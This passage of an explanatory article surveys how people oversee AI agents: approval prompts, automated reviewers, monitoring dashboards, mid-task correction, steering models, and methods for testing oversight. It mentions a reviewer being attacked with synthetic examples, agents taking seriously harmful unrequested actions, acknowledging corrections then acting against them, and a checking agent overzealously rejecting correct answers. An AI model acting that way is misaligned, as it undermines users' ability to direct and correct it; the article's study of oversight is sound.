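Designers can limit what an agent can do, so that fewer actions need approval. A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment where it can't damage anything outside. But someone has to configure each new capability, and the isolation is lost once the agent needs the network. A sandbox also doesn't help when the task requires an outside effect, such as a purchase.

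Fixed permissions allow or forbid particular actions in advance. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites its agent may visit, and Claude Code's auto mode has a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Such rules don't depend on a person staying alert, but they also don't take the situation into account. A $20 per-purchase limit would have blocked the $31 egg purchase, but it would still have allowed repeated mistaken purchases of $19.

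An agent may not need permission for an action that the user can undo, which is why Claude Code edits project files without asking. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied early Reddit discussions among users of the OpenClaw agent. These users tended to describe control in practical terms, as permissions, limits and the ability to roll back.

An automatic reviewer can take the situation into account and check every action. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, which uses such a reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what tasks. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic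 examples. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of examples it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards from manual approval for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. An automated reviewer that looks for harm will also let through actions that are harmless but unwelcome, such as a polite email that the user would never have sent.

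Prompts also keep people informed, even people who approve nearly all of them. A developer who has seen no prompts for two hours may suddenly have to take over after the agent is blocked three times in a row, with little idea of what it has been trying to do. The same kind of abrupt handover causes trouble in cockpits.

One engineer interviewed for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches to manual approval and reads each review.

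## How can people follow and correct an AI agent mid-task?

A user who no longer approves every action can still watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. This is harder than supervising an autopilot, because a language-model agent has no fixed list of modes for its user to learn. It can take any step its tools allow, in any order, and the user directs it in ordinary sentences, which it may misinterpret.

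An AI agent writes faster than people can read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each instruction led on average to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, the time the agent works before it stops, lasted only about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and some agents now run for hours or days.

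### What can the display show?

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, describe a free program that combines most of the current display patterns. It draws the user's agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Clicking on a desk opens several views of the same work:

| View | What it shows | What a user might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity feed | Reasoning, tool requests and results in order, each with its own visual style | The agent is searching the wrong folder |
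| Overview | A timeline of how long each activity took | One experiment has used most of the last hour |
| Console | The commands the agent ran and their output | An installation failed |
| Debug log | Each call to the language model and how much text it used | The agent keeps rereading the same long file |
| Files | Previews of working files and results | A chart has no labels |
| Sub-agents | Small figures beside the desk, each with its own record | One helper has stopped making progress |

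The last view matters because agents often delegate. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent passed at least one task to another agent. A user who reads only the main agent's feed may miss what the other agents did.

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentGUI with eight people, who answered questions about recorded runs, such as how long an activity took or which files the agent produced. Each person used AgentGUI for one run and the agent's ordinary dashboard for another. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 per cent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard.

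That is a large gain in finding information, but participants knew from the quiz where to look, so the result doesn't show whether they would notice a problem they weren't looking for. Participants also didn't have to redirect a running agent, and Zhao and colleagues list live steering by people as future work.

File previews have a different limitation, because they show only what ended up in the files. An agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file that exposes a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These developers would need both a list of the agent's actions next to the changed files and a reason to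 read that list.

### Summaries that open into detail

When an agent works on a long task, people need a summary they can expand wherever something looks odd. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides one for data analysis, where an agent may follow several lines of inquiry at once. It shows the analysis as a storyline over time. Each column of data is a thread that passes through the findings it contributed to, and clicking on a finding brings up the charts and code behind it.

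The user can also give instructions by clicking on the display. An analyst who sees the agent working on an unimportant column can mark that column "ignore", ask for more on a promising finding, or pause one branch of the analysis while the others continue. In a chat window, the analyst would first have to describe which of the many branches they meant. Users gave AdaLens an average usability score of 87 out of 100, which suggests they found it easy to use but does not show that their analyses improved.

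*From Watching to Steering* (2026) applies a similar layered record to coding agents, with layers ranging from the overall plan to single tool calls. It also proposes saving a user's corrections as reusable skills so that nobody has to repeat them.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an earlier design, *WaitGPT*, that lets users correct a single step. They first interviewed eight people who analysed data with ChatGPT. Seven rarely opened the code while the model was writing it and did something else instead. WaitGPT therefore draws the code as a diagram while it runs, with a box for each operation and small pictures of the tables passing between them.

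In one example, a lecturer asks for students' scores by background. The program joins a table of students to a table of scores, and the lecturer can see that the joined table has fewer rows than it should. The lecturer opens the "merge" box, changes the instructions to match the tables by student ID, and reruns the code. This keeps the rest of the analysis, whereas asking for the same correction in a chat might have made the model rewrite everything.

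Twelve people who tried WaitGPT said they could spot errors more easily and had more confidence in the results. That added confidence is welcome only if the results were better. The design works partly because the diagram needs only 11 kinds of operation, such as filter, sort and merge, which gives the user something close to a list of modes. An agent that books travel or negotiates with suppliers would be much harder to diagram this way.

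### Five ways to correct an agent

A correction can leave the earlier work in place, set it aside or mix it with the user's own changes:

| Correction | When it takes effect | What happens to work already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queued message | When the agent next reads its messages | It stays, and unwanted work may continue in the meantime |
| Interruption | At once or after the current action | Finished steps stay, but a half-finished one may need repair |
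| Edited task | When the agent rereads the task | It stays, even if the new task makes it useless |
| Return to an earlier state | When the user restores a saved point | Later work drops out of the current version, but its outside effects remain |
| Takeover | When the user starts acting | It stays, together with whatever the user changes |

Products offer different ways to correct an agent mid-task. In AgentGUI, a message interrupts the current turn, while an edit to the task waits until the turn ends. According to *steering conversations*, a help page for the workplace agent service Dust, a user can ask an agent that is building a chart to use bars instead of lines, and the agent will pick up the request while it is still working. Stopping the agent keeps everything it has done so far.

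If a user stops an agent that is writing a report, it helps to keep the unfinished work. If the agent has deleted 40 of 100 emails, stopping it saves the other 60 but does not restore the 40. A stop button should therefore come with a list of the actions the agent has already taken, showing which ones the user can undo.

Takeover is also difficult because the agent has to continue from a situation it did not create. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often users hand control back, counting a handback if the agent takes at least one more action after the person intervenes. A user who takes over three times and lets the agent continue twice has a handback rate of 67 per cent. A low rate could mean people enjoy finishing the job themselves, or that explaining the changes to the agent is more trouble than doing the rest.

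### Returning to an earlier point

A user who finds a mistake late may want to go back to just before it. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that makes this possible for teams of agents. It saves each agent's state before every message. When the user edits an old message, the tool restores the agents to that moment and starts a new branch. It keeps the old branch so the user can compare the two.

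AGDebugger can only approximately restore an earlier state. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the page's address and scroll position, but it can't restore what the website has stored on its servers. It also can't unsend an email.

The researchers tested the tool on two failed runs by a team of five agents. In one run, the task was to find how many times a baseball player had batted in 1977, and the record was 71 messages and 6,368 words long. Six people first looked for the errors, and spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Another eight got a list of those errors and half an hour to steer the agents to the right answer, and two of them succeeded.

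Those two participants had edited early messages. One edit told the agents to sort a table before reading from it, and the other told them to use code instead of searching the web. People who edited later messages often saw no obvious change, possibly because all the earlier text still had more influence on the model. The same message can also produce a different reply each time, so they could not tell whether an edit had worked. Participants still rated the ability to go back at 4.9 out of 5, and several said it helped them understand why the agents failed.

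Two successes out of eight is a poor result for experienced users who already knew what was wrong. The models were much weaker than today's, and half an hour is short, so the figure is weak evidence of current success rates. But users still cannot be sure whether an edit worked. The tool would be more informative if it ran the edited branch several times and showed how often the result changed.

How much people can fix by undoing an agent's work depends on what the agent did. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These actions most need approval beforehand.

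### Waits too short for an inspection

Tools like AGDebugger are designed for supervisors who have time to study a record. But many waits last only a minute or two, and the users Pu and colleagues interviewed could not predict their length. One said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". People who left got absorbed in something else, and people who stayed felt they were wasting time.

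Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a side panel for people to use while they wait for an agent to work. It reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and files, and lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula or a layout. It also suggests ideas and answers questions. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and a suggestion reaches the agent only if the user passes it on.

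Sixteen employees of a technology company each did two 15-minute tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made small web applications and half made videos. The waits averaged just over a minute in both conditions.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
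| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Felt they made progress while waiting | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants caught unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. With the panel, one realised halfway through that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without it, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared.

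Sidecar also doubled the mental demand on participants. Some of that was useful thought about the task, but participants also spent effort on suggestions that came too quickly or concerned steps too far ahead. A designer without a coding background had no use for comments on an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent had got its fonts. Many participants also watched Sidecar more than the agent's own output, so they might have missed a decision that the panel didn't show. The researchers did not score the finished products, and five participants said that novelty had contributed to their interest.

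### How often do people interrupt?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. This is probably because new users could refuse an action when the agent asked for approval, whereas experienced users more often let it act without approval and stopped it when something looked wrong.

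Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had nothing to do with errors, including the 7 per cent in which the user had enough help to continue alone. In 5 per cent, the user changed the requirements. The developers in Wu's survey also reported intervening when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for.

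Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns but objected to its output in 45.7 per cent. Waiting for the result is sensible when a turn lasts 45 seconds, but risks wasting much more time when it lasts an hour. Only about 59 per cent of the code that the agents wrote in these sessions ended up in the users' saved versions.

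An interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems people missed, and it also depends on whether users know enough to say what is wrong. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Having many controls will not help someone who can see that the result is wrong but can't tell what the agent should do differently.

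### Do agents keep to a correction?

An agent may accept a correction and later stray from it. Researchers use the term "goal drift" when an agent gradually replaces its overall goal with a smaller one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs the name of an actress to answer a question. It finds the name in its first search and then makes three more searches about the same film. Each search looks reasonable on its own, so a supervisor who checks actions one at a time could easily miss the problem.

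An agent in a team can put its own role ahead of the common goal. Shen and colleagues describe a checking agent that keeps rejecting correct answers because its job is to accept only those that are beyond doubt.

Tests that give an agent one instruction and score the result can't measure how it handles a correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) records a complete run on a website, then replays it and inserts a new request after a set proportion of the actions. This lets researchers compare early and late changes fairly across tasks of different lengths. *UserSWE* (2026) puts 11 coding agents through whole conversations with simulated users and reruns the software's tests after every turn. The reruns can show whether an agent carried out the latest request by breaking work it did for an earlier one.

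In the office-project experiment by Zhang, Kweon and Han, an agent often went wrong after the plan changed. When a separate program held it to the current plan, it completed nearly every project correctly. The same model could therefore do the work, and much of the failure came from not keeping to the plan.

Pilots can check the flight mode annunciator to see whether their request took effect. The equivalent for an agent might be a revised plan with the cancelled steps struck out and the next action marked. A reply such as "Understood" is much weaker evidence that a correction took effect, because an agent can acknowledge an instruction and then act against it.

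### When another model does the steering

A second model can monitor an agent for drift from its task when the user is away. *Wink* (2026) describes one that runs alongside a coding agent. In its example, the agent departs from the user's instructions, and the second model specifies which tool it should call and with what settings.

AgentGUI has an automated manager that checks the work when an agent stops. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the record and files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back with comments. In a test with four small models, the agent had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. A single audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent for one model and from 92 to 98 per cent for the largest. The scoring checked only that the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

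Shen and colleagues trained a model to intervene while an agent is working. At each step, the model takes about 0.3 seconds to judge whether the moment is critical. If so, it reasons for about 30 seconds and writes the agent a note of one to three sentences, which might name the next search to run.

To teach the model which moments matter, the researchers tried several notes at the same point and compared the final scores with those of runs without a note:

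priority = average of |score with a note − score without one|

Suppose the agent scores 0.4 when left alone, and 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after four different notes. The scores change by 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so the priority is the average change, 0.2. The formula counts harm as well as benefit because the moments when a good note can rescue the task are often those when a bad note can ruin it. A separate part of the training rewards notes that help.

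The table shows average scores on seven sets of search questions, where 100 means that the answers matched the reference answers word for word:

| System | No steering | Untrained steering | Trained steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, about one note per task | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
| Five agents, steering at a quarter of turns | 42.5 | 41.4 | 46.4 |
| Five agents, steering at every handover | 42.5 | 35.3 | 47.8 |

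For the single agent, trained steering also did better than a trained planner that advised it beforehand or a trained checker that reviewed its answer afterwards, which supports correcting agents while they work. But untrained steering at every handover made the five-agent team's answers worse and raised the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. All the agents ran on small models, and stronger ones may drift less or steer better without training.

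A person supervising this arrangement has to follow the notes as well as the agent's actions. Each note stays in the agent's instructions for only one action. If the interface doesn't keep the notes, the user will see the agent abandon a search without learning that it was following a note from another model. AgentGUI's manager produces an audit report, which is easier to check but arrives only after the agent has stopped. A live display would need to show each note beside the action that prompted it and the action that followed.

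The user and the steering model may also give the agent conflicting directions. The steering model compares the agent's actions with the task it was given. If the user changes the task in a message that the steering model doesn't receive, it may treat the new course as drift and push the agent back, much as the autopilot at Nagoya trimmed against the first officer. A user's correction should therefore go to both the agent and the steering model, and the user should be able to switch the steering off. In Shen's system, an operator can already make the steering model intervene less often by changing one threshold, without retraining it.

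## How are the principles turned into testable requirements?

No one can test a requirement such as "The operator shall be able to follow and direct the robot" until somebody decides who has to see what and who has to be able to change what. Johnson and colleagues devised coactive design to work this out from the task that people and machines share.

### Coactive design, step by step

The designer first divides the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one takes, such as knowledge, eyesight or strength. For each subtask, the designer then considers who could perform it and who could support the performer, and gives each party a colour:

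| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it alone, like a robot that finds its way around an office | Could make it more efficient, like a robot that works out the shortest route |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably, like a robot that sometimes fails to recognise a mug | Could make it more reliable, like a person who identifies the mug |
| Orange | Can do only part of it, like a robot that lifts 50 pounds and faces a heavier load | Has to help, by taking the rest of the weight |
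| Red | Cannot do it, like a robot with no means of opening a door | Cannot help |

A designer who looked only for what the robot can't do would find the orange and red cells but miss the rest. Johnson and colleagues think good and great teams often differ in how well they handle optional help, such as a warning or a second opinion.

Their small example comes from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on remotely operated robots. The robot can steer around obstacles, but it can't always tell whether an obstacle is passable, so it is yellow as a performer. A remote person could improve its judgement, and is yellow as a supporter. If the designer decides to support this kind of help, three requirements follow:

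- **Observability:** the person can see the obstacle.
- **Predictability:** when the robot needs help, it asks before going on.
- **Directability:** the person's answer changes what the robot does.

Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. The requirements don't specify a picture or a handheld, so another design could also meet them. A tester can check each requirement separately, for example by putting the robot in front of tall grass and then a rock, and recording whether it asks, whether people can tell the two apart from the picture, and whether the robot obeys a "no". The requirement to ask is the hardest to meet, because a robot that confidently mistakes the rock for grass will never ask.

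The last step is to recheck the table after each change, because a new mechanism can remove help that somebody was relying on.

### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each operated a simulated humanoid robot on three tasks: crossing rough ground, driving a car, and attaching a hose to a spigot and opening a valve. Each task had five runs of 30 minutes. To encourage autonomous robots, DARPA delayed the connection by at least half a second and limited the data that teams could send. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could take part.

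The table for picking up the hose led to a different decision for each subtask. With half a second's delay, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of work into reliable walking. A person recognises a hose easily, so instead of writing software for that, the team had the operator drag a virtual hose onto the real one in the robot's camera picture. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator could see the virtual hose slide away from the real one and drag it back to correct the error. The operator did this 34 times during the hose runs.

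The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the recording had removed the operator's chance to check it, a problem that was visible in the table. The team then let the operator preview and play the recording one step at a time, but whenever a step went wrong, the operator still had to abandon the recording and make another. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

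In the five hose runs, the operator used an average of ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts nine times per run to check them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from every failure.

That recovery mattered more than the 84 per cent success rate suggests. If every script had to succeed and failures were independent, the chance of completing a run of ten would be 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. The team could then have expected to complete about one of its five runs.

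The arm controls were a similar case. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real one could not reach the position. The other 1 per cent moved individual joints, but three of the five runs would have failed without those commands. A team that removed rarely used controls to simplify its display would probably have removed the joint controls.

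IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Each team's robot fell 12 times, so IHMC did not win by staying upright more often. But the ranking doesn't show how much of the lead came from coactive design, because the teams had different software and operators, and nobody entered a version of IHMC's robot designed without the method. IHMC's walking software would have helped under any design philosophy. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same controls without coactive design, but they claim that the method gives designers a repeatable procedure and a way to judge the results. To test that claim, someone would have to give the same robot to several design teams and have only half of them use the tables.

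### When two states look the same

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed a test that needs no participants. By this test, an interface is inadequate if the machine has two internal states that look the same to the user but respond differently to the same input, in a way that matters for the task.

Suppose a delivery robot has four states and a "Go" button:

| State | Display | What "Go" does |
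| --- | --- | --- |
| At its base | READY | Starts the route |
| Driving | MOVING | Nothing |
| Paused by the supervisor | PAUSED | Continues the route, stopping for obstacles |
| Stopped by an obstacle | PAUSED | Tells the robot that the obstacle is passable, so it drives over it |

The last two states fail the test. A supervisor who remembers pressing "Pause" can sometimes tell them apart. But if a child's scooter rolls in front of the paused robot, the robot goes from the third state to the fourth while the display still shows PAUSED. A supervisor relying on memory would wrongly assume the robot was still in the third state, and pressing "Go" would send it over the scooter. Labeling the fourth state BLOCKED solves the problem. If the two states differed only in whether a cooling fan was running, they could safely share a label.

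Real systems have too many combinations to check by hand. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how to automate the check. The analyst describes both the machine and the user's beliefs about it as sets of states, with rules for moving from one state to another. A program called a model checker then tries every possible sequence of events and reports any after which the two descriptions no longer match.

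Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so that the autopilot would level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot entered its levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which cancelled the levelling-off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

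A pilot might reasonably believe that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Rushby wrote this belief down as a second machine, and the model checker took 0.24 seconds to find the same sequence:

| Event | The autopilot | The pilot's belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot arms altitude capture | Will level off | Will level off |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Is levelling off, with capture disarmed | Will level off |
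| The pilot selects a vertical speed | Will climb without limit | Will level off |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by examining the design by hand, and had suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the altitude. The model checker found a new mismatch in their repair, because pressing the altitude-hold button would now disarm the capture unexpectedly. When Rushby fixed that, the model checker found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would think they had cancelled the capture, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the model checker searched all seven possible states without finding a mismatch.

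Such a proof can miss problems, as that last repair shows. The machine now matches the pilot's belief about it only if the pilot knows that the button has stopped working. The pilot has also lost one way to cancel the level-off, which makes the autopilot less directable.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any moment. The design remained free of surprises if a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot looked at it before every action. In the 2007 eye-tracking experiment, however, real pilots often failed to check the mode display even after changing the mode themselves.

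*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as proving properties of a suitably scaled model. The value of the proof therefore depends on how accurately the model represents the machine and its user. Rushby's approach does not cover a pilot who can't recall how the system works or has too much else to attend to. But it can check more of the possible sequences than test pilots, who can try only a small fraction of them.

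The ordinary program around a language model has a short list of states, such as running, paused and waiting for approval, although nobody can list the states of the model itself in this way. A designer could check whether the Enter key sends a message in one state and approves a command in another that looks the same.

### Guides for design teams

Most design teams use neither of these methods. McGeorge (2023) argues that forty years of guidance had little effect partly because researchers had not put it into language and tools that designers could use. McGeorge proposed a preliminary list of ten requirements for machines.

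*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) has a longer list of general requirements, collected from the research literature under ten headings, including observability, predictability and directability. It comes from MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. One requirement is that the automation shall "provide the operator the capability to redirect the automation's tasks". The design team interviews at least three to five experts in each role and uses their answers to make the requirement specific. For an automated telescope, the operator must be able to change the scan pattern and to redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

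These are much better, but a button buried in the fifth menu would still satisfy them. A tester also needs a pass mark, such as "nine out of ten trained operators can stop the dome within five seconds without losing the observations made so far".

McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the general requirements can also conflict. Under one, automation must not stop operators from exceeding normal limits when they think it necessary. Elsewhere, the guide advises designers to consider giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. Airbus's hard limits would break the requirement but fit the advice, so a team has to choose between the two before it can test anything.

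The guide also includes an interview for evaluating existing systems. McDermott and colleagues tried it in 2017 on a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. A progress bar showed what the planning software was working on, and operators could quickly pause or cancel a play. But plays that the software started by itself appeared without explanation, and moving vehicles from one play to another took too long. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. These findings are useful, but they are limited to what people noticed and could describe, and automation surprises often involve things people missed.

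Machines may be unable to meet some general requirements. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, studied teamwork for nuclear plants and warned that lessons from human teams don't always transfer to automation. For example, automation can't take responsibility, and it communicates only in fixed formats. The limit on formats is less true of language models, but the warning still applies to a requirement such as MITRE's that the automation "shall understand the goals of the human users". A tester could replace it with an observable requirement, for instance that the agent restates the goal correctly and stops when an action would defeat it.

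SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European aviation project, is for teams without a human factors specialist. It aims for 80 per cent of the results at 20 per cent of the cost. The team maps the present work as a tree of tasks, redraws the tree to include the new automation, and then answers a list of questions about what could go wrong. Seven principles guide the redesign, including that agents should be directable and that they should share their status and intentions.

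The second tree is useful because it shows effects on tasks that nobody meant to change. One of SafeTeam's examples is an assistant that predicts whether an airliner's approach to landing will become unstable. The project's table lists the pilots' monitoring of speed, track and descent, and their call-outs to each other, as affected. If pilots start waiting for the prediction, they may watch the speed less closely, even though the assistant has not taken over that job. SafeTeam leaves detailed interface design to other methods and warns that its framework cannot ensure safety by itself.

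The methods do different jobs:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coactive design | A task breakdown and an honest estimate of each party's abilities | Who must observe, predict or direct what | Whether real users manage it |
| Model checking | A finite model of the machine and a plausible user belief | Sequences that would surprise that user | Attention, memory and unusual beliefs |
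| MITRE guide | Interviews with experts | Requirements for one system | Pass marks |
| SafeTeam | A few workshops and a task tree | Affected tasks and their risks | Interface details |
| Staged surprises | A working simulator and representative users | Rates and times of detection and recovery | Surprises that nobody thought to stage |

### Staging surprises

Testing with real users is the most direct check, and in some fields it is fairly new. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote the briefing *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) because the US defence department was developing kinds of human-machine teams that had never undergone test and evaluation.

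In one kind of test, the experimenter makes the automation do something unexpected, then times how long the person takes to notice, how long they then take to act correctly, and how long the system then takes to become safe again. The total has to be shorter than the time available. If an aircraft has 20 seconds before it gets too slow, a crew that takes 8 seconds to notice, 5 to act and 10 to regain speed has failed, even though no single step seems long. NASA researchers who made an autothrottle fail silently used a related measure, the number of knots the aircraft lost before the pilots noticed.

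The results of a fault-detection test should include the people who never noticed the fault. If eight of ten people detect it in an average of five seconds and the other two miss it, reporting only the five-second average would be accurate but badly misleading.

Tests with small groups also provide only weak evidence that failures are rare. If all 20 pilots in a test recover, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 pilots with no failures. Giving 20 pilots 15 surprises each is no substitute, because they will expect more surprises after the first few.

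Testers have begun to apply similar methods to language-model agents. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic staged a surprise by replacing one approval prompt with a dangerous command. The AgentGUI study measured observability by timing people's answers to questions about recorded runs. *When Users Change Their Mind* and *UserSWE*, both from 2026, test directability by changing or adding requests partway through the work. Each of these tests covers only part of what a supervisor needs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have elements of both observability and directability, but sets no numerical pass mark for either.

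### Measures, and how to game them

A team that wanted to score an agent on all these properties could start with the following measures. Each is easy to improve without making the agent any better to work with:

| Property | Measure | How to game it | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | Stop the work at random and ask what the agent is doing, what has changed and what it can't do | Design the display around the questions | Write new questions after the display is finished |
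| Warning of limits | Share of failures that a warning preceded | Warn constantly | Also report the share of warnings that were right |
| Predictability | Ask people what the agent will do next, and compare | Ask when nothing is about to change | Score the moments of change separately |
| Directability | Share of corrections that appear in the final result, and the time each took | Test only "stop", or count "Understood" as success | Include partial corrections, and check the files or the world |
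| Interaction burden | Minutes of the supervisor's attention per finished job | Hide problems, so that there is less to read | Report missed errors beside it |

The predictability score is probably the easiest to inflate. Suppose a tester interrupts an agent at 100 random moments, and it continues what it was doing in 90 of them. Someone who had never seen the display could score 90 per cent by always answering "it will carry on". That person would be wrong all ten times the agent changed course, which is when a supervisor most needed to know.

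Rushby suggests measuring a system's complexity without participants, by the size of the simplest mental model that can keep track of the system. If that model needs many states, the system may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. A designer can game this measure too, by leaving awkward states out of the system's description.

Software collects intervention counts automatically, but these counts leave out problems that nobody noticed. IHMC's recovery from all eight failed scripts is better evidence because it shows that the operator could see the problem and act on it.

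Test scores also become less informative once designers know what faults to expect, because they can tune the display to those faults. People outside the design team should choose the faults and reserve some for testing the next version.
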